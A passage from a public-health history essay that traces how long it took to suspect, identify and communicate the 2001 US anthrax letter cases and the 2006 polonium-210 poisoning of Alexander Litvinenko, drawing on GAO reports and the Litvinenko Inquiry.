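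Recent events also made a textbook disease seem possible, although the doctors considered it seriously only because of what was on the slide. Some of the suspected 11 September hijackers had reportedly lived in Palm Beach County, taken flying lessons there and asked about crop-dusting planes, and there was a small airport across the road from the hospital. Wolff remembers saying that, after the attacks, this bacillus was more likely to be anthrax than it would have been two weeks earlier. In Tokyo, by contrast, a mistaken report of an explosion had sent doctors in the wrong direction.

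The slide was informative because Stevens was so ill. Spinal fluid normally contains no bacteria, and his contained many. The same routine test on fluid from the New York assistant's sore was negative. The New York doctors had harder cases to recognise, so the Florida doctors were not necessarily better. But by the time anthrax was this easy to see in Stevens, it was almost impossible to treat. Kaye and Bush put the death rate at more than 95% once anthrax reaches the brain and its lining. On the day Stevens died, Bush told reporters that it is almost always fatal even with the right antibiotics (CNN, 2001). Stevens had received one of them, doxycycline, on his first day in hospital.

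The state laboratory was ready because of decisions made three years earlier. After a 1998 workshop on bioterrorism, CDC and its partners set up a network of laboratories with written procedures and standard testing materials. Perkins and colleagues, who worked at CDC, report that scientists from state health laboratories learned to identify anthrax in the autumn and winter of 2000, about a year before the letters. Popovic, a coauthor, led the training, so they had reason to judge it favorably. The training probably explains why Florida could confirm the diagnosis within two days of receiving the specimen, but it cannot explain Bush's suspicion, which came before the state laboratory was involved.

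### "Just an isolated case"

Tommy Thompson, the US health secretary, told a White House news conference that Stevens's anthrax appeared to be "just an isolated case" and that there was no evidence of terrorism. The Daily Cardinal's *Fla. man has anthrax; no link to bioterrorism* (2001) dates the officials' statements to a Tuesday, but they must have come after Thursday's confirmation. If nobody had attacked Stevens, he had presumably caught it from an animal or from soil.

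There were reasons to think Stevens had caught anthrax naturally. Doctors had reported only 18 cases of inhaled anthrax in the United States in the twentieth century, and Kaye and Bush write that all of them came from exposure at work, usually to a contaminated animal product. Stevens liked the outdoors and had just come back from a trip to North Carolina. He also seemed to be the only patient, and Barry Abrams, another of his doctors, wondered why there were no other cases if this was terrorism. Eight other people were already ill, but their doctors had not recognised the disease.

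Kaye and Bush draw the opposite conclusion from the same history, arguing that inhaled anthrax is so rare that even one case should raise the possibility of an attack. This seems right for a photo editor with no known contact with livestock or hides. Thompson's statement was still literally true, because investigators did not yet have evidence of an attack.

Investigators began looking for the source immediately, and the FBI was at the hospital about two hours after the confirmation. *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) describes how they checked the places Stevens had visited in the 60 days before his illness, including his home, shops and where he fished and cycled. All 44 samples from outside his workplace were negative. Of 12 samples taken at his workplace on 5 October, two were positive, one from his computer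 keyboard and one from his mailbox. By 6 October the investigators had concluded that somebody had contaminated the building deliberately. The public heard this more slowly. PBS NewsHour (2001) reported on 9 October that investigators had ruled out the obvious environmental sources, and federal agents announced a criminal investigation the next evening.

The belief that Stevens's anthrax came from a natural source probably harmed nobody at American Media. From 8 October, health officials recommended antibiotics to 1,114 people who had spent time in the building. Only one of his colleagues developed the disease, and that colleague had already been ill since September.

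### How the news reached other doctors

That colleague was Ernesto Blanco, 73, who delivered the company's mail. A Miami hospital had admitted him with pneumonia on 1 October, the day before Stevens arrived at JFK. The Seattle Times reports that South Florida hospitals received an alert after the confirmation and that Blanco's doctors then singled him out. They reported him to the health authorities on 4 October, the day the Stevens case became public.

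Proving the diagnosis took longer. A swab from his nose grew anthrax, but a positive swab shows only exposure. His blood cultures were negative, probably because he had already started antibiotics. As late as 10 October, PBS NewsHour's *Florida Anthrax Investigation* (2001) described him as not sick with the disease. The laboratory diagnosis came on 15 October.

On 9 October, five days after the Florida announcement, New York City's health department told CDC about a patient with a suspicious sore. Laboratory results for the two NBC employees followed on 12 October, and the publicity led the infant's doctors to reconsider their diagnosis of a spider bite that same day. By 19 October the laboratories had diagnosed all seven early skin patients. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax* suggests that news coverage was probably important in prompting patients, doctors and laboratory staff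 to come forward.

A general request for vigilance had achieved much less. On 11 September, a week before the first letters, CDC had recommended watching for unusual illnesses, yet doctors still missed the skin cases. A doctor who mistook one for a spider bite would have seen no reason to report it.

After the Florida case, health departments sent out guidance by fax, e-mail, website and CD-ROM, and set up hotlines and training seminars. No single method reached everyone. GAO found that many private physicians had no e-mail or web access and that some health departments did not have current telephone numbers for them. One state realised that it could not directly contact its dermatologists, the specialists most likely to see skin anthrax. Hospitals in one affected area were receiving patients with flu-like symptoms every day and did not know how to tell influenza from anthrax, so their association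 began daily conference calls to collect questions for CDC and others. CDC's emergency centre received 8,860 telephone inquiries between 8 and 31 October from health workers, police, fire departments and the public. One local fire department asked what protective equipment to wear and waited weeks for the health department's answer.

CDC published guidance in its weekly bulletin from 12 October onward. In the 19 October issue, it advised laboratories to suspect anthrax when a previously healthy person had a skin ulcer or a rapidly worsening respiratory illness. The first nine patients had already been diagnosed by then, so this guidance could help only later ones. Medical journals also published quickly, but 21 of the 22 patients had fallen ill before November. The *New England Journal of Medicine* put a clinical review by Swartz (2001) online on 6 November, and the NIH Clinical Center (2001)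 announced that month that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* had posted case reports early to show doctors what to look for.

### Did early treatment save lives?

Six of the 11 patients with inhaled anthrax survived. Kaye and Bush compare the 45% death rate with 89% for earlier American patients and 86% in a 1979 outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and they attribute the improvement to the prompt diagnosis of Stevens. *Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax* (2001), a study of the first ten patients, lists earlier recognition as only one possible explanation, along with better antibiotic combinations, better supportive care and differences in the patients or the disease.

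In the same study, eight of the ten patients first sought care while the illness was still in its early, flu-like phase. Six of them received an effective antibiotic that day, and all six lived. The other two, both postal workers, went home without one and died. If treatment had made no difference, the chance that the two who died would be the two untreated patients was only one in 28. The sample is tiny and nobody assigned the treatments at random, but this comparison is fairer than one with patients who were already close to death when treatment began.

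But early treatment did not always depend on recognising anthrax. Blanco received ciprofloxacin in hospital for pneumonia, and he recovered. The choice of a broad antibiotic seems to have mattered more for him than the diagnosis.

None of the skin patients died. CDC estimates that skin anthrax kills about 20% of untreated patients but fewer than 1% of those who receive antibiotics, and several of these patients had received antibiotics for something else. Missing these cases may have done more harm by depriving investigators of an early warning. A diagnosis in New York at the end of September would have pointed to media companies, and perhaps to their mail, before Stevens reached hospital. It would probably have come too late for him, since he appears to have inhaled the spores on 19 September and was ill by the end of the month. But it could have given investigators more than a week before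 the second set of letters, postmarked 9 October, entered the mail.

### The three intervals

In the table, the time to front line starts on 4 October, when anthrax was confirmed in Florida and doctors elsewhere could first have learned that the disease was present. Starting from the first description of anthrax would be of little use for 2001, because textbooks had described the disease for decades. The two New York patients are the only early skin cases with a recorded date of contact with medical care.

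| Patient | Time to suspicion | Time to identification | Time to front line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens, Florida (inhaled) | 6 hours | About 54 hours | None, since his own doctor suspected it |
| Blanco, Florida (inhaled) | 3 days | 14 days | Less than a day |
| NBC assistant, New York (skin) | At most 8 days | 11 days | At most 5 days |
| Infant, New York (skin) | 10 to 13 days | 13 to 16 days | 8 days |

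## The postal workers exposed to anthrax, 2001

The second set of anthrax letters, postmarked 9 October, went to two senators in Washington, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. By then Stevens's death was national news, and CDC was advising the Postal Service on the risk to its staff. CDC thought people who handled sealed mail might catch skin anthrax, which is easy to treat, but were very unlikely to catch the inhaled form. Four employees of the sorting centre on Brentwood Road in Washington then developed inhaled anthrax, and two of them died.

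### Why CDC thought sealed mail was safe

GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (2004), a review of the response at five sorting centres, gives three grounds for CDC's view. No postal worker in Florida or New York seemed to have caught anthrax from the earlier letters. The recovered letters had been taped shut, so the danger appeared to begin when somebody opened one. And the scientific literature suggested that natural spores clump together, do not float easily and cause inhaled anthrax only in large numbers. According to The Nation's *The Anthrax Fumble*, CDC's Mitchell Cohen said the agency had relied on limited information from one letter, sent to the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw.

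This evidence was weaker than it looked. Postal workers appeared healthy partly because laboratories had not yet diagnosed two in New Jersey who already had skin anthrax. CDC also told a Senate committee on 31 October that it had at first assumed all the letters contained the same material. But the powder in the Daschle letter became airborne more easily than the material sent to New York.

Officials then passed on the conclusion without the doubts. On 15 October New Jersey's state epidemiologist told workers at the Trenton sorting centre that their chance of catching anthrax from an unopened envelope was "infinitesimal".

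### Brentwood stays open

The dates below come from GAO's timeline.

| October 2001 | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 12 | The Daschle letter passes through Brentwood |
| Monday 15 | An aide opens the letter; staff nearby get nasal swabs and antibiotics |
| Tuesday 16 to Wednesday 17 | The Hart Senate Office Building closes, first in part and then completely |
| Thursday 18 | Quick tests at Brentwood find no anthrax; a Brentwood worker who will die on Sunday seeks medical care |
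| Friday 19 | A hospital tells CDC that it has admitted another Brentwood worker with possible inhaled anthrax |
| Saturday 20 | A hospital admits a third worker; according to postal officials, CDC sees no reason to close Brentwood without a confirmed case |
| Sunday 21 | CDC confirms the case admitted on Friday; the sorting floor closes and staff begin to receive antibiotics; the first worker dies |
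| Monday 22 | The second worker dies; the Postal Service learns that laboratory samples from Brentwood are positive |

Brentwood, which had about 2,500 employees, therefore stayed open for six days after the aide opened the letter. In that time the Postal Service arranged the tests, although CDC considered them unnecessary. It says it also asked for nasal swabs and medication for the staff. Health officials replied that neither was needed.

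A local hazardous materials team carried out the quick tests on the Thursday, and GAO concludes that the negative results created a false sense of security. Such a test can miss anthrax if the sample contains too few spores. A contractor began taking samples for laboratory analysis that evening, but the results did not arrive until Monday. Investigators eventually found anthrax in 27 of 39 vacuum samples from the building.

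Another reason for doubt emerged on Thursday, when CDC confirmed skin anthrax in a New Jersey mail carrier. Within hours, the Postal Service closed the Trenton centre on the recommendation of state officials, who wanted to test the building. CDC had not at first thought the closure necessary, because skin anthrax is so treatable. The Postmaster General held a press conference at Brentwood that day and assured staff that they were not at risk of inhaled anthrax. Health officials later advised those who had taken part to take antibiotics.

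On Saturday Brentwood's plant manager toured the building with a CDC doctor who wore no protective clothing. The manager took this as a sign that the building was safe. He later told GAO that he would not have been there, or let anyone else in, if he had known it was contaminated.

### The care of the two men who died

The men were Thomas Morris Jr. and Joseph Curseen Jr. The first to die had sought care on Thursday 18 October, but no hospital admitted him until Sunday, when doctors suspected inhaled anthrax and he died. GAO does not record what he was told on Thursday, or whether he raised the possibility of anthrax himself.

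The other man went to a hospital that Sunday, where staff judged his chest X-ray normal and sent him home. He returned on Monday. Doctors diagnosed inhaled anthrax, and he died that day. CDC had confirmed the first Brentwood case on Sunday morning, but GAO doesn't give the time of his first visit, so it is unclear whether staff could have known about that case before they sent him home.

Two other postal workers, whose illness was not obvious either, went to Inova Fairfax Hospital in Virginia, and both recovered. Altman and Kolata, in *Anthrax Missteps Offer Guide to Fight Next Bioterror Battle*, report that the first did not seem very ill, but a CT scan of his chest showed signs of anthrax. The second complained of the worst headache of his life. His chest scan and spinal fluid lacked the classic signs, and doctors diagnosed anthrax only after seeing the bacteria in his blood.

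Hospital doctors could therefore find the disease at this stage if they kept testing, but a doctor who accepted the official view that postal workers were not at risk of inhaled anthrax had less reason to. That view may have affected the care of Morris and Curseen, but no document shows what their doctors had heard or believed.

### The Canadian study

Canadian military scientists had recently studied how dangerous it would be to open an anthrax letter, after a hoax letter on 30 January 2001 led the government to close a building in Ottawa. *Risk Assessment of Anthrax Threat Letters* (Kournikakis, Armour and colleagues, 2001) describes their experiments, which used a harmless bacterium in place of anthrax. The scientists concluded that opening such a letter could very quickly endanger both the person holding it and others in the room.

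The report is dated September 2001, the month the first letters were sent. According to Altman and Kolata, Kournikakis sent it to CDC in early October, after American investigators had linked the disease to the mail, but nobody there read it. CDC officials learned of it through other channels about three weeks later, probably after Brentwood had closed.

GAO's 2003 review of the public health response describes conditions at CDC in which a report could go unread. Few people had time to read their e-mail, and no group was responsible for collecting and analysing everything that came in. CDC also had no nationwide list of outside anthrax experts and had not compiled the relevant scientific literature, so its staff had to do this research during the emergency, which slowed their guidance.

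On its own, the study probably would not have corrected CDC's mistaken belief that a taped letter was safe to sort. It was about opened letters, and CDC already believed that people who opened them were in danger. The scientists had noticed some spores escaping from closed envelopes, but they had not measured this or tested what a sorting machine does to an envelope.

The study did bear on CDC's third reason, that spores do not float easily. CDC said in a 12 October advisory, which the Postal Service gave to its employees, that anthrax would be very difficult to make into a form that could spread through the air. The Canadian results gave reason to worry about what would happen if somebody had managed it. If CDC had read the report when it arrived, it would have had perhaps a week to think about this before the Daschle letter reached Brentwood.

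### What nobody knew, and what did not arrive

Nobody knew how much anthrax would escape from a taped envelope as sorting machines squeezed it at high speed. Scientists were also unsure how many spores a person had to inhale to fall ill, and they still disagreed in 2003. Better communication would not have answered either question. Public health officials told GAO that, until postal workers fell ill, there was no evidence that handling unopened mail could cause inhalation anthrax.

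Army scientists analysing the powder from the Daschle letter had information that should have made CDC less confident. On 15 October one of them called the powder "weaponized" in a conference call, although the Army later modified the term. CDC's liaison at the FBI passed this on to CDC colleagues in the early hours of the 16th, five days before Brentwood closed. CDC later said it might have acted differently if it had better understood the significance of what it had been told.

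More detailed findings took longer to arrive. The Army briefed the FBI on 19 October with nobody from CDC or the Postal Service present. CDC asked the FBI for the information that day. The FBI says it provided the information on the 22nd, but CDC's liaison says the 24th, and GAO could not establish which date was right. The director of the District of Columbia's health department first read the word "weaponized" in a newspaper.

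On 12 October, before any test had found anthrax in a post office, the Palm Beach County health department in Florida offered antibiotics to the postal workers most likely to have handled American Media's mail. New Jersey's epidemiologist learned of this only a year later, from a CDC publication. He told GAO that if he had known at the time, the state would very likely have tested the Trenton centre immediately and might have urged that it be closed.

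The Center for Health Security's *2001 Anthrax Letters* reports that Brentwood staff knew from the start that the mail machines often damaged envelopes and that cleaning the machines blew large amounts of dust into the air. This was a good reason to question whether a sealed letter stays sealed, though it did not prove that an envelope would release enough spores to kill somebody. CDC's staff could have learned about the damage and the dust by asking the people who ran the machines.

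### The officials' defence

When a draft of GAO's report called CDC's reasoning "assumptions", CDC objected that it had drawn inferences from the best available science and from what it had observed in Florida and New York. California Healthline's *CDC Faces ‘Harsh Criticism’ for ‘Slow’ Anthrax Response* quotes Thompson, the health secretary, as telling lawmakers that officials "made the best decisions they could". CDC also pointed out that in a natural outbreak the first cases are usually a good guide to how people are becoming infected. An attacker, however, can change the method between letters.

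There was little evidence to go on. Dr. Henderson, a federal health official who had helped write a 1999 medical guide to anthrax, told Altman and Kolata that the guide relied mainly on 18 American patients, limited information about the outbreak in Sverdlovsk and a small amount of laboratory and animal research. He and others concluded afterwards that scientists should avoid drawing firm conclusions from so little data. A senior CDC scientist was harsher, telling Congress in July 2002 that the agency "clearly did not know what we did not know".

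The defence makes a convincing case that CDC could not have known sealed letters would leak so badly, but it justifies the advice less well, because CDC did not tell the Postal Service how uncertain its conclusion was. Postal managers told GAO that they would have decided differently had they understood this.

Officials in Palm Beach County also had very little evidence when they decided to hand out antibiotics. The county's health director argued that the only risk of acting at once was criticism for wasting public money. The drugs also had side effects, and CDC worried that widespread use would encourage resistant bacteria. But these risks seem small for a few days' supply to workers in a building that an anthrax letter was known to have passed through.

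### Two groups of employees

Senate staff got antibiotics on the day the aide opened the letter, but Brentwood's staff waited until the following Sunday. GAO attributes the difference to circumstances. The Senate had visible powder and a letter that said it was anthrax, whereas nobody at Brentwood had seen a spill. Different people were also in charge, since the Capitol had its own physician and the Postal Service relied on CDC.

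Many Brentwood employees suspected discrimination, and later events strengthened that suspicion. Senate staff had received Cipro, a brand of ciprofloxacin that the news media had presented as the best drug for anthrax. Postal workers got generic doxycycline. It was equally effective against this strain, cheaper and less likely to cause side effects, but officials did not explain the change well. The Center for Health Security also reports that CDC teams in biohazard suits collected samples at Brentwood while employees were still working there.

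Janice Blanchard of the research organisation RAND and her colleagues later held group interviews with 36 Brentwood workers, nearly all of them African American, and seven Senate employees, most of them white. Relias Media's *Postal workers lost trust in fed response to anthrax* summarises the results. The postal workers felt that officials had not treated them with respect. Some mentioned the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld treatment for decades from Black men with syphilis. Workers with hearing impairments said that nobody had arranged to keep them informed. Many workers had asked their own doctors or local hospitals for advice, but the doctors and hospitals had no information either.

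The Senate employees had lost confidence too, but they blamed inconsistent messages from too many officials. They spoke well of the Capitol physician's office, which already provided their regular care. Only seven Senate employees gave interviews, too few to show how common these views were among Senate staff.

Mistrust may have affected later decisions about treatment. In December, CDC offered exposed people an anthrax vaccine that regulators had not approved for use after exposure. The Center for Health Security reports that 38% of the Senate staff accepted it, compared with 2% of the affected media and postal workers. Opposition to the plan from the postal workers' union and the health departments in New Jersey and Washington may also have influenced these decisions.

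### Would earlier antibiotics have saved them?

The first two intervals in the table are for Brentwood and start when the first man to die sought care. The other three measure how long certain information took to reach people who could have used it.

| Interval | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to suspicion | The first man to die seeks care, 18 October | A hospital reports possible inhaled anthrax in a colleague, 19 October | About a day |
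| Time to identification | The first man to die seeks care, 18 October | CDC confirms the colleague's anthrax, 21 October | About three days |
| Time to front line: Canadian study | Kournikakis sends it to CDC, early October | CDC officials learn of it | About three weeks |
| Time to front line: detailed Army findings | Army briefs the FBI, 19 October | CDC's liaison receives them, 22 or 24 October | Three or five days |
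| Time to front line: Florida's use of antibiotics | Florida offers them to postal workers, 12 October 2001 | New Jersey's epidemiologist learns of it, October 2002 | About a year |

Hospitals diagnosed anthrax fairly quickly once they suspected it, but the disease also develops quickly. Postal workers fell ill four to six days after exposure, so people exposed on 12 October would have fallen ill between the 16th and the 18th. The Brentwood workers would probably have received antibiotics before they had symptoms if they had been given them on the 15th, when the Senate staff got theirs.

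The drugs would probably have worked. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* reports that nasal swabs from 28 of 625 people potentially exposed at the Hart building were positive, and that none of the building's staff developed anthrax. There was no untreated group, so some of the 28 might have stayed well without the drugs. GAO describes preventive antibiotics as apparently effective, but notes that typically only about 40% of people followed the full course and that the health department had no system for monitoring the nearly 10,000 people taking them.

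If officials had waited until 18 October, when Trenton closed, antibiotics might have come too late to prevent the illness but could still have treated it. The first man to die sought care that day, and in the study of the first ten patients, everyone treated that promptly with an effective antibiotic survived. Delay is dangerous because antibiotics kill the bacteria but have no effect on toxins already in the body. When Brentwood's staff began receiving antibiotics on Sunday afternoon, the first man to die had been ill for at least three days.

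## The poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko, 2006

Doctors in London looked for the cause of Alexander Litvinenko's illness for almost three weeks, and nuclear weapons scientists confirmed it only a few hours before he died. The doctors had no test comparable to the microscope slide that showed a doctor in Florida the likely cause of Robert Stevens's illness six hours after Stevens reached hospital. The Litvinenko Inquiry's *Report into the death of Alexander Litvinenko* (2016) gives the most detailed chronology. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Robert Owen, heard evidence from the doctors in 2015 and had the medical notes from both hospitals.

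### From a stomach bug to bone marrow failure

Litvinenko, who was 43, drank tea containing polonium-210 at a London hotel on 1 November 2006. He ate a good dinner at home that evening and began vomiting in the early hours of 2 November. The following night his wife, Marina, called an ambulance. The crew thought he had a bug or flu and advised him to stay at home. He then developed pain and bloody diarrhoea, and on the afternoon of 3 November a second crew took him to Barnet Hospital in north London.

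Doctors there diagnosed gastroenteritis with mild dehydration. This was a reasonable first guess, because vomiting and diarrhoea usually come from an infection and his white blood cell count was high. Experts later judged that this early rise was consistent with a dose of polonium on 1 November, but nobody could have interpreted it that way at the time. The hospital gave him the antibiotic ciprofloxacin from 4 November.

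A laboratory then found a toxin from the bacterium *Clostridium difficile* in his stool, which seemed to support the diagnosis. But this infection often follows a course of antibiotics, so it was weak evidence about what had first made him ill. It also did not explain why his platelets and white cells had fallen to abnormally low levels within days, since a gut infection usually raises the white cell count.

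The doctors' next explanation was a drug reaction. Some drugs suppress the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, but Litvinenko had been seriously ill before he took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Andres Virchis, a blood specialist who took over his care on 13 November, thought neither gastroenteritis nor the antibiotic explained his illness.

By then Litvinenko's hair was falling out. He reminded Virchis of a leukaemia patient who has had intensive chemotherapy and whole-body irradiation before a bone marrow transplant. The comparison was close, since the polonium was irradiating him from inside. Somebody wrote in the notes that radiology should "check radioactive sources of poisoning", and on 15 November staff tested him with a Geiger counter, which registered nothing.

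*Diagnosis and treatment of polonium poisoning*, a clinical review, describes early vomiting followed by hair loss and bone marrow failure as typical of radiation sickness. Litvinenko had shown this sequence by mid-November. The signs narrowed the cause to something that kills dividing cells, but did not prove it was radiation, because chemotherapy drugs can cause similar signs.

### The patient's own explanation

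Litvinenko suspected poison within days of falling ill. Barnet had admitted him under the new identity he received with his asylum in Britain, so the staff could not infer his past from his name. He told them who he was after the laboratory found the bacterial toxin. On about 9 November, Marina asked his consultant, Dean Creer, whether somebody could have poisoned him. She said he knew dangerous people who had poisoned and killed a friend. Creer replied that the symptoms were common and that deliberate poisoning was unlikely.

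Creer would have been right about almost any other patient. Nick Bateman, a director of Britain's National Poisons Information Service, said in *Murder most mysterious* (Jones, 2006) that patients very rarely die before doctors have identified the poison. But Litvinenko had publicly accused his former employer, Russia's security service, of serious crimes. The doctors at Barnet at first gave this little weight, although it was much more specific to their patient than the news about the hijackers that had made anthrax seem more likely to the doctors in Florida.

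Even if the doctors had taken Litvinenko seriously on 9 November, they would not have known which poison to look for. Bateman said that a doctor could do ten million tests and still miss the right toxin, and that the only way forward was to interpret the symptoms. Computer programs that suggested a poison from a list of symptoms already existed, but he thought a good doctor would always do better. A toxicology witness at another inquest explained that a general screen detects very few poisons, and the witness's laboratory did not test for radioactive material (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Transcript day eight*, 2017). The practical benefit of suspecting poison earlier would have been an earlier call to a poisons unit, which Barnet consulted after Virchis took over.

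### Why thallium seemed right

On 16 November Ivan House of the poisons unit at Guy's Hospital told Virchis that early results pointed to thallium, a toxic metal. Doctors at Barnet started treating Litvinenko that evening with Prussian blue, a pigment that binds thallium in the gut. Late the next night an ambulance took him to University College Hospital (UCH) in central London, where doctors were considering a bone marrow transplant.

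Thallium makes hair fall out, and the amount in Litvinenko's blood was above normal. He also said he felt much better after starting Prussian blue. John Henry, a well-known toxicologist with an interest in rare poisons, examined him on 18 November and agreed with the diagnosis of thallium poisoning. Henry's agreement was less independent than it looked, because Litvinenko's friend Alex Goldfarb had told Henry the day before that the poison was thallium.

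The best reason to doubt thallium poisoning was in the same blood test, which showed a thallium level that was abnormal but too low to indicate poisoning. Thallium usually damages the nerves, and Litvinenko had no significant nerve damage. A doctor could have checked this usual effect in TOXBASE, the poisons database for British clinicians. Nor did thallium explain why he had lost almost every kind of blood cell. Amit Nathwani, the blood specialist in charge at UCH, was worried about these discrepancies by 20 November. His registrar called Guy's, where a colleague said that thallium did not appear to be the primary cause. By 22 November the doctors were certain that thallium was not the cause and stopped the Prussian blue.

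The timing of the thallium result may have been the most damaging thing about it. It came one day after the Geiger counter had found nothing, so the doctors had a positive laboratory test for thallium and a negative test for radiation. In Owen's chronology, nobody raises radiation again until 21 November.

### The spike at Aldermaston

That day, Dr Dargan of the Guy's unit told Nathwani that only a few agents would damage the bone marrow and the lining of the mouth and gut while sparing the rest of the body. He suggested looking into radioactive substances and gave Nathwani contact details for the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston, which designs and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads. The pharmacist at UCH had also suggested radioactive material or chemotherapy drugs. Nathwani remembered this as the first time anyone had raised the possibility, although it appeared in Barnet's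 notes from six days earlier.

Henry had changed his mind too. He told journalists outside the hospital that the poison was probably radioactive thallium, because Litvinenko's white cell count had "gone down to zero" (The New York Sun, *Radioactive Thallium Suspected In Poisoning of Russian Ex-Spy*). The article also mentions that the KGB had used radioactive thallium in a failed attempt to kill a defector, Nikolai Khokhlov, in 1957. Henry was wrong about the element but right that the poison was radioactive. A detective sergeant, Mike Jolly, saw the interview on television and suggested to a senior officer that they test for radioactivity. The police sent blood and urine samples to Aldermaston, where they arrived early that evening.

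Scientists there worked through the night. They first used gamma spectroscopy, which measures the energies of a sample's gamma rays. According to Watson's 2015 BBC account, *Litvinenko*, the result looked negative except for a small spike at 803 kiloelectronvolts, barely above the background. Another scientist, who had worked on Britain's early atomic bombs, happened to overhear colleagues discussing the spike and recognised it as the faint gamma signal of polonium-210. *Lethal Specks*, in the London Review of Books, mentions that bomb designers stopped relying on polonium from the early 1950s, which may be why it took a veteran to recognise the number from memory. Nuclear data tables also list it, so the younger scientists might well have found the answer without this luck, though perhaps not that night.

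The police, forensic scientists, Aldermaston staff and Nicholas Gent, an expert from Porton Down, met on 22 November to discuss the result. They thought the polonium reading was probably an anomaly caused by the plastic bottle that had held the urine. Gent presented five possible causes of the illness. One was a radioactive source inside the body, which fitted the reading, but the group considered this unlikely too. Their doubt was understandable because the signal was so faint and the poison so improbable, and they sensibly asked for another litre of urine.

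That litre arrived in the early afternoon of 23 November. This time the scientists looked for alpha particles directly. The physicist Norman Dombey explains in *Death of a Dissident* (London Review of Books, 2007) that they collected the polonium on a silver disc, to which it sticks, and measured the energy of the particles it gave off. The energy matched polonium-210. Aldermaston gave the police the result between about 3 and 5 p.m. Litvinenko's heart stopped at 8:51 p.m., and a doctor pronounced him dead half an hour later.

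Watson puts the alpha result on the morning of 23 November, which cannot be right if the sample arrived after midday. The Home Secretary's statement four days later, published by the Home Office, also puts the police confirmation of the finding in the late afternoon. Watson adds that the doctors heard on the evening of the 22nd that the poison was probably polonium-210, which is plausible despite the doubts at that day's meeting. *The case of the murdered Russian spy in London*, from the defence research institute RUSI, reports that somebody spoke that evening to the director of the Health Protection Agency, then the public health body.

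### Could a physics student have found it?

One complaint after Litvinenko's death was that the doctors had missed something any school physics student could have found. According to this complaint, students learn to tell alpha, beta and gamma rays apart, so the hospital should simply have checked samples from the patient for all three.

This has some merit, because the physics is elementary and Litvinenko's body contained plenty of polonium-210 to detect. Dombey notes that a millionth of a millionth of a gram produces more than a hundred counts a second on an alpha counter. *Individual Monitoring Conducted by the Health Protection Agency in the London Polonium-210* (Bailey, Birchall and colleagues, 2010) gives a first rough estimate that implies about 300 decays a second in every millilitre of Litvinenko's urine. A student who dried a few drops and held an alpha detector close to them would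 probably have seen that they were radioactive.

Even a gamma detector could have worked if it had been sensitive enough. Bailey and colleagues estimate the smallest amount of polonium-210 that their agency's shielded whole-body monitor could detect in a person in 45 minutes. Going by later estimates of his dose, Litvinenko had absorbed about 200 times that amount. The hospital might also have tested for radiation damage, which, according to the review of polonium poisoning, a count of abnormal chromosomes can reveal. Nathwani's team did take samples to look for chromosomal changes, but not until about 20 November.

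But the imaginary student has the large advantage of already knowing that the patient is radioactive. The doctors had to suspect radiation, distrust a negative test and find somebody who could test urine for alpha particles. A laboratory also had to measure the energy of the particles, because detecting them was not enough to identify the poison.

Until about 13 November nobody suspected radiation, so neither the right instrument nor knowledge of alpha particles would have helped. By 15 November the doctors had suspected it and tested for it, but their test could not detect an alpha emitter inside the body. Someone at the bedside who knew this would have asked for a urine test next. Perhaps one of the doctors did know but considered an alpha emitter too unlikely to pursue, especially after the thallium result arrived. Either way, a small piece of agent-specific knowledge, available in any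 physics textbook, would have helped most at this stage.

Access to the instrument caused less delay than either of these. Aldermaston detected the signal within a day of receiving a urine sample and confirmed it a day later. If Barnet had sent a sample on 15 November, it might have had an answer by the 17th, before Litvinenko moved to UCH.

Dombey argues that the cause of Litvinenko's illness would have remained unknown almost anywhere else, because London had radiation physicists next door to the hospital and Aldermaston within reach. He describes the case of Roman Tsepov, who ran a security business and died in St Petersburg in 2004. Tsepov seemed to have food poisoning, then his white cells fell to a seventh of the normal level and his doctor concluded that something was destroying his bone marrow. Nobody established what it was. Dombey suspects polonium but has no test result to support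 this, so the case is only evidence that other doctors could see a similar pattern without identifying the cause.

### Would an earlier answer have saved him?

Litvinenko almost certainly could not have been saved. *The polonium-210 poisoning of Mr. Alexander Litvinenko*, a reconstruction of the dose from urine, blood and tissue, estimates that his organs generally received between about 20 and more than 100 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation). As a rough comparison, the clinical review says that bone marrow damage begins to make people ill at 0.7 gray. The reconstruction concludes that death was inevitable, and one of its scientists, John Harrison, told the Inquiry the same.

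No treatment could have removed enough of the polonium. *Selected Political Criminal Poisonings in the Years 1978–2020* recommends washing out the stomach only within an hour of swallowing the poison, and Litvinenko still felt well that evening. The other option is a chelating drug, which binds the metal so that the body excretes it faster. Doctors in Russia tried this on another contaminated person from 2 December. Harrison, Smith and colleagues calculate in *Collateral contamination concomitant to the polonium-210 poisoning of Mr Alexander Litvinenko* that the drug raised excretion about fifteenfold in urine and fourfold in faeces, but prevented less than a tenth of the total dose. This was mainly because treatment had started a month late.

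Litvinenko could have had the drug in his first week, when it would have done more. But even if it had halved his dose, most of the organs the scientists assessed would still have received 10 gray or more. Bateman told Jones that doctors can do nothing for someone with polonium poisoning.

Early diagnosis could have mattered with a smaller dose. Litvinenko's hair showed that he had taken in polonium once before, in October, at about a hundredth of the later amount. The dose reconstruction suggests that this alone might have killed him over months or years by damaging his kidneys. Chelation would have had a better chance against that dose, and a diagnosis would have warned him before he went to the hotel on 1 November. But no doctor would have had a reason to test him in October. His only known illness that month was vomiting on the 16th, from which he recovered within about two days, and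 experts doubted that polonium had caused it.

### The search for other people and places

The identification came just in time to protect the pathologists. They examined the body on 1 December with special precautions against radiation, and one of them, Dr Cary, called the examination "one of the most dangerous post-mortem examinations ever undertaken in the Western world". Without the result from Aldermaston, a pathologist might have opened the body with only the usual protection, knowing only that the man had died of unexplained organ failure.

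Hospital staff had spent almost three weeks caring for Litvinenko without knowing what was in his body. The Health Protection Agency asked them, and hundreds of others who might have come into contact with the polonium, to collect their urine for 24 hours. Everyone excretes a trace of natural polonium, so the agency set a reporting level above the usual range and estimated a radiation dose for anyone who exceeded it. It described doses of 6 millisieverts (mSv) or more as being of some concern. The annual limit for people who work with radiation is 20 mSv.

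Bailey and colleagues report results for 753 people, one of whom they could not categorise. The table shows the totals and the most relevant groups.

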